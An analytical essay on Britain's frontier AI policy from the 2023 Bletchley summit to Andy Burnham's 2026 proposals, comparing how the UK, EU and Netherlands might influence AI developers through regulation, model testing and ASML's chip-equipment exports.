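In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "catastrophic" harm. Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to test such models but said he would not rush to regulate them. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a House of Lords committee argued within months that focusing too narrowly on safety would leave Britain behind its competitors and dependent on foreign firms. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models.

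CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how later summits moved away from safety towards investment and national sovereignty. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also said that deals with authoritarian states would leave countries dependent on a foreign master, a clear reference to China.

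About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. This explanation is plausible, since many safety advocates also found the text weak. Downing Street denied following the United States, although one Labour MP told *The Guardian* that Britain had little room to do otherwise. Ministers may well have both objected to the text and wanted to stay aligned with the Americans.

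Three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The timing suggests American influence, though Kyle acted before the United States renamed its own institute in June. The new name may have protected the institute, which continued to test frontier models before release and study how people might lose control of them.

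Britain's failure to introduce a frontier AI bill is better evidence that it wanted to please Washington. *The Guardian* reported in late February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. They later talked of a wider bill that would also cover copyright, but did not introduce that one either. Britain gained less than it hoped from its caution. It signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, but Washington suspended it that December in a trade dispute.

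Lobbying by domestic AI developers explains less of British policy than of French policy, because Britain has no domestic company comparable to Mistral. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Musicians and publishers, the most vocal British industry groups in the debate, wanted stricter rules on training data. American developers had less visible influence, since the institute can test their unreleased models only with their consent. Ministers who wanted to keep that access had a reason not to threaten the developers with legislation.

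### What changed under Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked him to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain effectively had such a ban already, because it lacked the data centres to develop a frontier model and copyright law made doing so illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

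John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies works without permission risks a civil suit from their owners, but the law does not forbid training. Even if it did, the ban would not protect Britain from models trained elsewhere. Narayan made a similar point in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island". He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

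A week later the government proposed an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as a very broad power to inspect and test developers anywhere in the world and penalise those that refuse. Miller's *Cyber security* describes it as a way to gather information after somebody loses control of an AI agent and an incident follows. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* supports the narrower reading but adds that secondary legislation will follow, so ministers could settle the clause's scope later. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

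The Commons committee wanted much more, and on 18 November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, with a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

Burnham changed his tone within two weeks. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and that on 29 November the institute warned him by letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute was highly uncertain about this. The next day Burnham told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek a "Manchester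 Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public. Burnham named AI that improves itself without human direction as the danger, but none of the guardrails would limit how fast companies automate their research. The release mentions no frontier AI bill, and the government had not introduced one by early December.

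The British government seems less eager to please Washington than it was in 2025. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Burnham's warning contrasts sharply with Trump's view of AI as a contest with China. British officials also cite China, but as a likely attacker, which is a reason to test models and strengthen defences. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks China is probably the country best equipped for an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Still, some fear falling behind. On the day Burnham spoke, the Labour MP and former technology secretary Liz Kendall wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain must prepare for AI or risk decline.

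### What middle powers can still do

A large market gives a government power over companies based elsewhere. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that Europe could use trade and the size of its regulated market to influence how even open-source developers release models. Companies can respond by keeping their models out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to measure how often they had done this.

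| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing, compared with the United States | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Act's frontier duties had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached Europe late. Soon afterwards, the US order on Claude Fable 5 cut off European users overnight. GovAI concludes that American security policy may now be the bigger obstacle to European access. If so, giving up safety rules might not protect that access.

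Britain's main asset is its testing institute, which has more than 100 technical experts and about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. Its testers have examined both American and Chinese models, and their findings can influence governments that distrust what companies or rival states say. China might still hesitate to accept a close American ally as a referee. The institute also cannot make anyone submit a model or act on its results, so its evidence would have more influence if combined with the EU's power to restrict sales.

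The Netherlands has a different kind of influence through ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to manufacture the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government licenses their export and, under American pressure, has never allowed one to go to China. In principle, it could also refuse machines to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which would slow the growth of computing power everywhere. This would restrain AI only slowly, because chipmakers already own many machines, though they need ASML to service them. It would also invite retaliation from Washington, which could withhold the American parts used in each machine. ASML would surely object too. It asked for a pause in the AI Act, and it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025.

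The Dutch could more realistically use this power to bargain. In the Match Act's talks with allies, they could accept limits on ASML's sales in return for a concession on AI safety, such as European access to American test results. ASML's records could also help verify a US–China limit on computing power. The company knows where it has delivered its machines, including the older ones that Chinese factories use, and inspectors could use that information to estimate how many advanced chips each country can make.
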